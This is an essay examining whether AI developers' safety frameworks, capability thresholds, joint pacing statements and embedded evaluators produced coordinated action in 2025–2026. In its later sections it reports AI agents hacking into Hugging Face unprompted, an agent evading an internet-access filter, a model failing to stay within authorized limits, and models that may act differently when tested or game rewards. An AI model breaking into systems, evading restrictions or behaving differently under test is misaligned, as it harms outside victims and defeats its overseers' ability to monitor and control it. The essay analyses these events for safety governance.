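Independent tests of the models avoid this difficulty, though they measure how models behave rather than whether developers keep their commitments. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up whose co-founder also hopes to start a "race to the top", launched a tracker in December 2026. One of its tests concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three developers have frameworks, but a reward-hacking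 rate isn't a bioweapons threshold, so these results don't show that any of them broke a commitment. The tracker's more relevant finding is that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

### Chinese developers

Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original Seoul signatories. 01.AI and MiniMax signed later. None of the three had published a framework by December 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had none in mid-2026. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which are not Seoul signatories, had none either. Chinese developers also made commitments at home in December 2024, through China's AI Industry Alliance. These included safety teams and red-teaming, but a company could do both without committing to stop at any threshold, as was also true of the White House pledge.

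Little is known about whether the companies keep these promises. The index's reviewers considered Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers and credited it with some incident-response arrangements. They thought the Chinese companies' grades largely reflected government regulation, and criticized the companies for leaving the most serious risks entirely to the state. A Chinese developer might reply that it needs a voluntary framework less if the government already tells it what to do. Testing that reply would require examining the regulations and how officials enforce them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI but leaves out China because Rost could not read the Chinese texts well enough to assess them fairly.

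This gap matters for the bioweapon case because the three Chinese companies in the index release models that anyone can download. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can check every answer with a classifier, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the classifier out. Even a company that wanted to match Anthropic's safeguards would therefore need a different method, or would have to avoid releasing its most dangerous models for download. Mistral's models have the same problem.

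### Form and substance

Critics can fairly say that most companies copied the form of Anthropic's policy and left out much of the substance. Half of the frameworks lack at least one of METR's elements, the companies have no common test for their thresholds, and several have withdrawn the promise to pause. When companies published the first batch of frameworks for the Paris summit in February 2025, some readers already questioned whether a policy that a company could drop for commercial reasons fulfilled the Seoul pledge.

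Defenders reply that a common form was valuable because legislators could use it, as California's did when they required large developers to follow a published framework. This was real progress on the slower route to regulation that METR and Karnofsky described, but it may not have needed twelve companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by May 2024, and three examples may have been enough for a legislature to copy. The later frameworks mainly showed that different kinds of company could produce one too.

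The California law also has the same weakness as voluntary commitments. Anterola and colleagues note that it penalizes a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for falling below a standard that applies to everyone. A cautious company that sets a strict threshold therefore takes on more legal risk than a careless one that sets a loose threshold, which gives both a reason to promise less.

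The form is therefore not enough for premise 1, which requires developers of similarly capable models to have similarly effective protections, because attackers can switch models. Of the three companies in the table, Anthropic has come closest to promising this. In its 2026 policy, it promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it had strong evidence that they were more effective and if it could do so at comparable cost. Williams and Freund encouraged other companies to make the same promise.

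## Whether a crossed threshold gives rivals and governments clear evidence

A developer that wants its rivals to match its safeguards has to convince them that the models are dangerous enough to need those safeguards. According to premise 2, testing provides clear evidence of this danger once a model crosses a threshold. Tests had produced no such evidence for biological weapons by early 2026. The evidence on cyberattacks is better, partly because a computer can quickly check whether an attack works.

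### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly and easily. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that a model posed little risk, but passing the tests wasn't strong evidence of high risk either. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity".

A made-up example shows how a test can stop being useful in this way. Suppose 99% of models that could guide a novice to a weapon would pass a test of biological knowledge, as would 80% of models that know the textbooks but couldn't guide anyone. A company thinks there is a 40% chance its new model is dangerous. If the model fails the test, that estimate should drop to about 3%. If it passes, the estimate should rise only to about 45%. The test was useful while models were still failing it, but a pass gives the company very little new information.

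The result should change a sceptic's estimate even less. Someone who put the chance of danger at 2% should raise it to about 2.5%. If both sides think safeguards are worth adding once that chance exceeds 10%, the company should add them and the sceptic should not, even though neither has misread the result.

Anthropic was in much the same position as the company in the example. Under its policy, doubt was enough to trigger stronger safeguards. Rivals had not promised to act on Anthropic's doubts, and a government usually needs stronger reasons to impose burdens on a whole industry. Anthropic admitted that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case" when it asked others to act.

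Clearer wording would solve only part of this problem. Karnofsky's 10% threshold is far more exact than Anthropic's "substantially", but someone would still have to measure a novice's chance of success, which a quick test of a model's knowledge can't do.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

To get better evidence, Anthropic supported what it called an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do practical laboratory work. It didn't name the trial, but the description fits the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, helped fund that trial.

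The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the web and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the web. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

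Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. For each task, the researchers set a goal but gave no instructions, and they included irrelevant materials in the inventory. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

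Hong and colleagues' main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.759). More of the AI group succeeded at cell culture (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

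So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers then combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they hadn't planned to do before seeing the results. This analysis suggested that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than doubled their chances. The researchers put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, even though more of its members did not go on to finish.

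Sceptics can cite the main comparison, which showed no benefit, while worried officials can point out that the interval includes a doubling, the lower end of what Amodei said Anthropic's measurements suggested in mid-2025. The 5.2% can't be compared directly with Karnofsky's 10%, because the participants had eight weeks instead of six months and never carried out the steps as a single project. They also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder. But 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and a determined attacker might use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

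The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so they could use these models only in the last part of the trial. Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the final session, and Google DeepMind had already assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Some delay is hard to avoid because cells take days to grow and researchers must then analyse the data and decide whether it is safe to publish.

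This delay weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one. If the mid-2025 models had clearly helped novices, newer models would presumably have helped at least as much, so the finding would still have supported safeguards. A finding of little or no help is much weaker evidence about newer models. But even an alarming result would have arrived months after the tested models became available to the public.

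### Two precautionary ratings in 2025

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It published a report on them, which it now regards as an early version of the risk reports its 2026 policy requires. Other companies and governments could read about the safeguards, but Anthropic had no proof that the model had crossed a threshold.

OpenAI did something similar in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It treated the system as having High capability in biology and published test results. OpenAI also chose this classification as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

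Some developers introduced similar protections after May 2025. OpenAI continued to treat its later models as High in biology, and Anthropic says that some companies have added bioweapon classifiers like its own. But Google DeepMind judged in November that Gemini 3 Pro was below its own threshold. Because the companies word their thresholds differently, outsiders can't tell whether Google DeepMind thought its model was less dangerous or just applied a different test.

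Governments did less about the specific danger, since the new laws in California, New York and the European Union mainly required developers to publish frameworks. Hong and colleagues list the White House among the bodies that in 2025 named AI-related biological risk as an important subject for study. This suggests that officials took the risk seriously but didn't consider the question settled.

OpenAI's rating came two months after Anthropic's and may have started the chain that Anthropic had hoped for, but the companies could also have reached their decisions separately. OpenAI had been committed to testing its own models since 2023, and both companies' models were getting better at biology. Better evidence of influence would be an official who cited Anthropic's results as a reason for a rule, or a company record showing that a rival added classifiers because of those results. Anthropic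 itself claims only "some of this effect" on agreement about the risks.

### The cyber rating of September 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the level above High. This first rating was precautionary. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organizations test the model before release.

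Less than four weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the threshold, which OpenAI had earlier described as a possibility. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model on 3 September with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity.

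Some of the evidence was public. ThaiCERT (2026), Thailand's computer emergency response team, reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. This is more convincing than a good score on a biology exam, because testers can run an attack program to see whether it works, without guessing how well a novice would use it. But a perfect score doesn't prove that the model can break into many well-protected systems. Full proof would be hard to publish because details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers.

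OpenAI kept Astra's most powerful cyber tools from most users. It also warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ThaiCERT, a government body, responded to the rating within days. On 4 September it advised organizations to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks, but it imposed nothing on developers.

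Anterola and colleagues had found in July that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had a threshold matching OpenAI's Critical level, so these rivals had no equivalent rating to apply to their own models. Developers made joint promises that autumn, but they had other reasons to do so. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack that did not involve Astra. The promises could have followed from the attack, the rating, political pressure or some mixture of them.

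### What would persuade a rival

A sceptical rival could reasonably ask whether its own model would get the same result on the same test. Anterola and colleagues found that developers often rely on private tests, so outsiders struggle to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold. Their proposed shared minimum would help with cyberattacks but doesn't yet cover biology. For AI that automates AI research, they suggest measuring the usual pace of progress and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. That approach would fit the thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

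Someone other than the developer also has to check the result. A company can save money by deciding that its model is below a threshold. It can also gain from deciding that the model is above one, because a Critical rating advertises the model's capabilities and stricter rules might cost its rivals more than they cost the company itself. Independent testers could address both concerns if they had access to the model and the developer's methods and were free to publish their findings.

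Speed is the hardest requirement to meet in biology, because only the slow tests are informative. Hong and colleagues call for continuous testing of how people use AI in laboratories. A permanent programme could keep trained staff, approved procedures and a control group ready before each new model came out. This would remove some of the delay, but the laboratory work would still take weeks.

Cyber tests may have a different problem if models can tell they are being tested. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects more capable models to get better at this. If a model behaves differently when tested, a good result is harder to trust, even when the test is fast and the tester is independent.

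### Perplexity as a shared measure

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and doesn't require testing particular skills. They would then agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go past it until they had reached a stated safety goal, such as developing a successor to the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

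A model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To calculate perplexity, take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, invert these probabilities, multiply them together and take the nth root, where n is the number of tokens:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a language model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

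OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, so lower scores are still better. The conversions in this table assume natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine learning.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, capable of fluent conversation | About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4, capable of useful step-by-step reasoning | About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
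| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| The range in which Pachocki expects more transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The averages are geometric means, because perplexity multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. Small changes in the score have accompanied very large changes in what the models can do. Pachocki acknowledges, however, that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

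One advantage of perplexity is that a developer can measure it early, before teaching the model to follow instructions or carry out long tasks. It would also reflect improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would not capture. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

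Comparing companies is harder, as Pachocki admits, because they use different training data and different test texts. OpenAI's published scores were measured on its own internal code, which most rivals can't see. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that a developer can lower perplexity just by changing its vocabulary size. Suppose two models predict the word "unhappiness" equally well, each giving it a probability of 1/4. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2.

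Microsoft was able to compare its MAI-2 Base model with the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI let it test on OpenAI's data and both companies split text in the same way. It reported a score of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's model. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other companies might instead report how well their models predict each byte of text, the small unit in which computers store it. Differences in vocabulary would then not affect the comparison, since every company would count the same bytes. The companies would still need a common test set that none of them had used for training.

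Perplexity also doesn't reflect gains from extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Pachocki concedes that extended reasoning has made models far more capable without reducing their perplexity. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's chart shows little change in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that period, OpenAI first rated a system High in biology. A limit based only on perplexity would probably not have captured that increase in capability, and a developer that had reached the limit could keep making its models more dangerous by teaching them to reason better.

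Pachocki also notes that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve. He expects that as models approach that score, smaller improvements will bring larger gains in intelligence. Evenly spaced limits therefore wouldn't make each step equally safe.

The more serious weakness for premise 2 is that a low perplexity score is not evidence of any particular danger. A sceptical company could accept that its model had reached 0.70 and still ask why that was a reason to stop. Perplexity would be more useful to developers that had already agreed to limit their models and needed a number to check, though they would also need tests of reasoning, cyber skills and biology.

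Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. To pass the first, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor what its models do. They complained that OpenAI was making important safety decisions, such as its costly pause in training in September, without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

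The proposal for limits leaves out the terms that a rival would need to see before agreeing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a rush of advances in pretraining, the stage whose progress perplexity measures, as soon as 2027. If he is right, developers may have only months to settle those questions.

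## What developers agreed on in 2026 and what they then did

In September 2026, the heads of several rival AI companies said publicly that AI development needed to slow down. This was the closest thing so far to a real test of premises 3 and 4, that evidence of danger leads to agreement and that agreement leads to joint action. The companies agreed in words, and some took costly steps separately, but by early December they had not jointly committed to a common limit that someone outside each company could verify.

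### Where the agreement came from

By the end of July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking for a way to pace AI development. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. The employees warned that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control them. The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan at Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and several senior staff at Google, so some of them were also helping to decide how fast their companies developed AI.

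In the same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without being asked to. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which led Amodei to worry that within six to twelve months a future group of agents, more capable but just as badly behaved, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

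Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, added to the pressure by resigning in the week of the essay. He warned that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the industry's agreement came after his warning. Altman said that pacing had already been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

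None of these events was a model crossing a threshold in a safety framework. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical less than two weeks before Amodei's essay. Under the original theory of change, a result like this should have brought companies together, but it wasn't one of the two things Amodei said had convinced him.

Tests still contributed to the alarm, though less formally. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, explained why she signed the employees' letter by citing CyberGym and ExploitGym, two tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. An engineer at Google who had evaluated AI capabilities for three years called the recent pace a shock. Both worked in the industry and had watched results accumulate over months. It is harder to persuade rivals and officials with a single public result, as was intended.

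Rival developers can dispute whether a high test score means that a model is dangerous, but they can't easily deny a break-in with an outside victim, such as the attack on Hugging Face. They also had reason to think that a similar incident could happen to them, since Anthropic's models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

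Developers got a warning from this incident, and the agents did little damage. A terrorist who makes a pathogen with a model's help might give no such warning, so developers can't count on a mild accident to create agreement about biological weapons in time. Thresholds were meant to prompt action without waiting for an incident.

### What the companies promised

The joint statements of 2026 became more specific over the autumn, at least about dates and procedures:

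| Statement | Who joined | What they asked for or promised | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | 1,171 employees | A request that the US government support work on tools for pacing | None | Nobody |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Anthropic, with OpenAI promising to match its pledge | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | Anthropic committed at once; OpenAI gave no date | Evaluators whom the company chooses |
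| White House Accord, 29 September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Outside auditors, internal controls and review by a board committee | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor whom the company hires, and its own board |
| Paris call, November | Ten companies and six governments | Some independent testing, early warnings and shutdowns in emergencies | None reported | Unclear |

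The employees wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, and made no promises of their own. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

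Amodei proposed three steps in his essay. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access close to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He promised only that Anthropic would take the first step. He also wrote that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while legislation was still on its way, although he thought some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

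Altman called the evaluators "a great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that it didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to act on safety. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with the essay. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* also lists Google DeepMind as a supporter of a slowdown, and Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as opponents.

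The essay committed its supporters to little because it set no maximum rate of progress. Amodei defined pacing as taking adequate time to make models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and he ruled out any halt to training. A company could release a new model every month and still say it had taken adequate time over each one. Without a numerical limit or a test, rivals would struggle to show that it had broken its commitment.

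Seventeen days after the essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the Trump administration. SpaceX signed on behalf of the business that includes xAI. The Accord contained a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, officials met the companies and announced dates, which Reuters reported:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
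- **By 31 January 2027**, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim to have" an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it has complied.

The controls target almost exactly what went wrong at Hugging Face, which is further evidence that the incident shaped what companies agreed to more than any threshold did. The milestones concern supervision, and a company can meet all of them without delaying the training of its next model. This helps explain how Nvidia could sign although its chief executive opposed a slowdown.

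The Accord came closer to joint action than anything else that year. Six direct or indirect rivals accepted the same duties and dates, whereas the sixteen companies at Seoul had done so only for publishing a document. But the milestones set no common standard for the result. If two companies each hire an auditor in December, both meet the deadline, even if one auditor finds that the company's models often break into outside systems and the other finds that this never happens. Neither company has a right to see the other auditor's findings.

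The fourth statement, the Paris call for AI safety and security, has a different group of supporters. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere among the ten companies that joined the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The signatories agreed to disclose the capabilities and risks of their frontier models, develop and follow common technical standards, and monitor and report on their systems. The companies also promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong.

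That last promise would be the most demanding in any of the four statements if it defined "wrong" and gave someone the authority to order the shutdown. Mistral would also find it difficult to keep, because it can't switch off copies of a model that users have already downloaded. Mistral didn't keep its Seoul pledge either, which gives some reason to doubt that it will keep this one.

Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed the Paris call when Canada announced its support. Google and Meta had both signed the Accord, so they were willing to make some joint promises. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both documents, but if only those two make a promise, an attacker can still use several other capable models. According to BetaKit, it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the call.

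### What the companies did

OpenAI had slowed down before Amodei asked anyone to. In August it stopped for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, and held back its largest planned run until the end of the month. In late September, after an agent got around a filter meant to restrict its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

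These decisions were expensive, which makes them better evidence of sincerity than a social media post. But OpenAI was responding to faults in its own systems, and it would have had good reason to stop even if no rival had mentioned pacing. It didn't make stopping conditional on its competitors doing the same. OpenAI also put off going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News.

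Anthropic's main sacrifice came later. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to make its weights more secure and improve its alignment work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei was willing to extend it. The delay is a clearer example of pacing than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong with that model.

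Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it.

The delay looks much smaller when measured against the speed of progress. In November, METR reported that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the previous rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic would make as much progress in one year as it used to make in 1.9 years. If it stopped all its research for six weeks of the year, it would still make about 1.7 years' worth. In fact it delayed only the pretraining of one model, which leaves researchers free to do other work. Amodei had suggested in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is less than an eighth of a year.

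Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If such a model arrives every six weeks, the rule would keep each one out of that research for a third of the time before its successor appears. Researchers could use the previous model in the meantime, so research would slow by less than a third. Amodei presented the rule as a small first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement.

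New models kept coming out through the autumn:

- OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay.
- Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after it.
- Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day after it signed the Accord, and restricted access at first.
- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7 were both among the models that Gray Swan's tracker covered in December.

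None of these releases broke a promise, since no company had agreed to release fewer models. They might have come sooner without the extra safety work. A count of releases is a poor measure of pacing because companies can use a model for research without selling it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* records the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that the recent acceleration shows up only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. If a company shelves a release for safety reasons, the public can't misuse the model, but the company may still use it to build the next one.

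Anthropic can be criticized for speeding up while its chief executive, Amodei, was telling everyone to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports both facts. They don't show hypocrisy by themselves, because most of the period that METR measured came before Amodei's essay, and the acceleration was one of his reasons for writing it. Repeating the measurement in 2027 would be a better test. If Anthropic is serious about pacing, the rate should at least stop rising.

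The companies acted separately. OpenAI paused in August and September, and Anthropic disclosed its delay at the end of November. Rivals could use the time to catch up with whichever company stopped. If both had accepted a six-week delay at the same time and let someone verify it, their relative positions would have stayed about the same, and both would have gained time for safety work.

### How much the embedded evaluators could see

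Amodei considered the promise of embedded evaluators the key to verifying any later agreement on pace. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators were to check whether a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished models.

Anthropic began to deliver on this within five weeks. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

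METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it needs the company's approval to publish. It has the weakest rights of the outside evaluators, even though it covers the danger for which developers first wrote their thresholds. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

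OpenAI took two months and delivered less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each organization what it needs for a particular evaluation. METR's first assessment, for example, covers misaligned behaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, though METR can set its own priorities within it.

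Employee-like access is different because it lets evaluators discover problems by chance and look into them. Suppose an evaluator hears at lunch that agents in another team's project have been getting around their restrictions. An evaluator with general access could check the records that afternoon, while one whose contract covers a single training run would have to ask the company to widen it.

Apollo Research has six people working within OpenAI for four months on whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this. Under a further restriction, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

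Mowshowitz also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. If the Accord becomes the standard, a company can satisfy it with an ordinary auditor, and the joint promise would have made it easier to retreat from a stronger individual one. Mowshowitz allows that the pilot may lead to fuller access. That is possible, since the agreements are described as the first phase.

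Both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to Reuters, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Their concern is understandable, since a person who knows how a model was trained could be very useful to a competitor. thezvi accepts that even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to protect. But developers choose their own evaluators, so they might replace one that presses too hard with one that is less demanding.

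METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might eventually be able to tell each company whether the other was keeping a joint commitment. For now, there is no common limit for METR to check, and each company controls what METR can reveal about its confidential work.

### A threshold for automated research

Anthropic has thresholds for the danger that most worried the employees and Amodei. In 2026, before placing staff at the company as embedded evaluators, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It also reviewed the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

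Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of her colleagues' report and the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a separate analysis of where the company stood against the policy.

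This was much closer to the original plan than the autumn's joint statements were, because a developer had written a threshold and an independent organization with unusual access had checked it. METR estimated that overall progress had roughly doubled in speed, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

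But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The people who needed persuading therefore couldn't see it. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, and it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

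Some of the remaining evidence is weak. For example, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gathered those estimates through interviews and informal polls. If the company's progress has only doubled, either the employees are overestimating the benefit or something other than their work, such as computing power, limits that progress.

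McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. Evidence about faster AI research is useful mainly to rivals, so a developer has the strongest reason to hide it from the people it most needs to convince. This is a difficulty for premise 3 that doesn't arise in quite the same way with biological weapons, because a company's rivals have no use for evidence about weapons and it can show them that evidence in private.

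An evaluator that both sides trust could avoid part of this problem by reporting only its conclusion. Rivals and governments would then rely on METR's judgement without being able to repeat its analysis. That might be enough for an official deciding whether to prepare rules, but a competitor deciding whether to give up a lead would probably want more.

### Coordination between governments

Governments also took modest steps towards coordination. During the Chinese president's state visit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue talking. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese government an AI dialogue. Amodei welcomed the reporting channel in his November essay.

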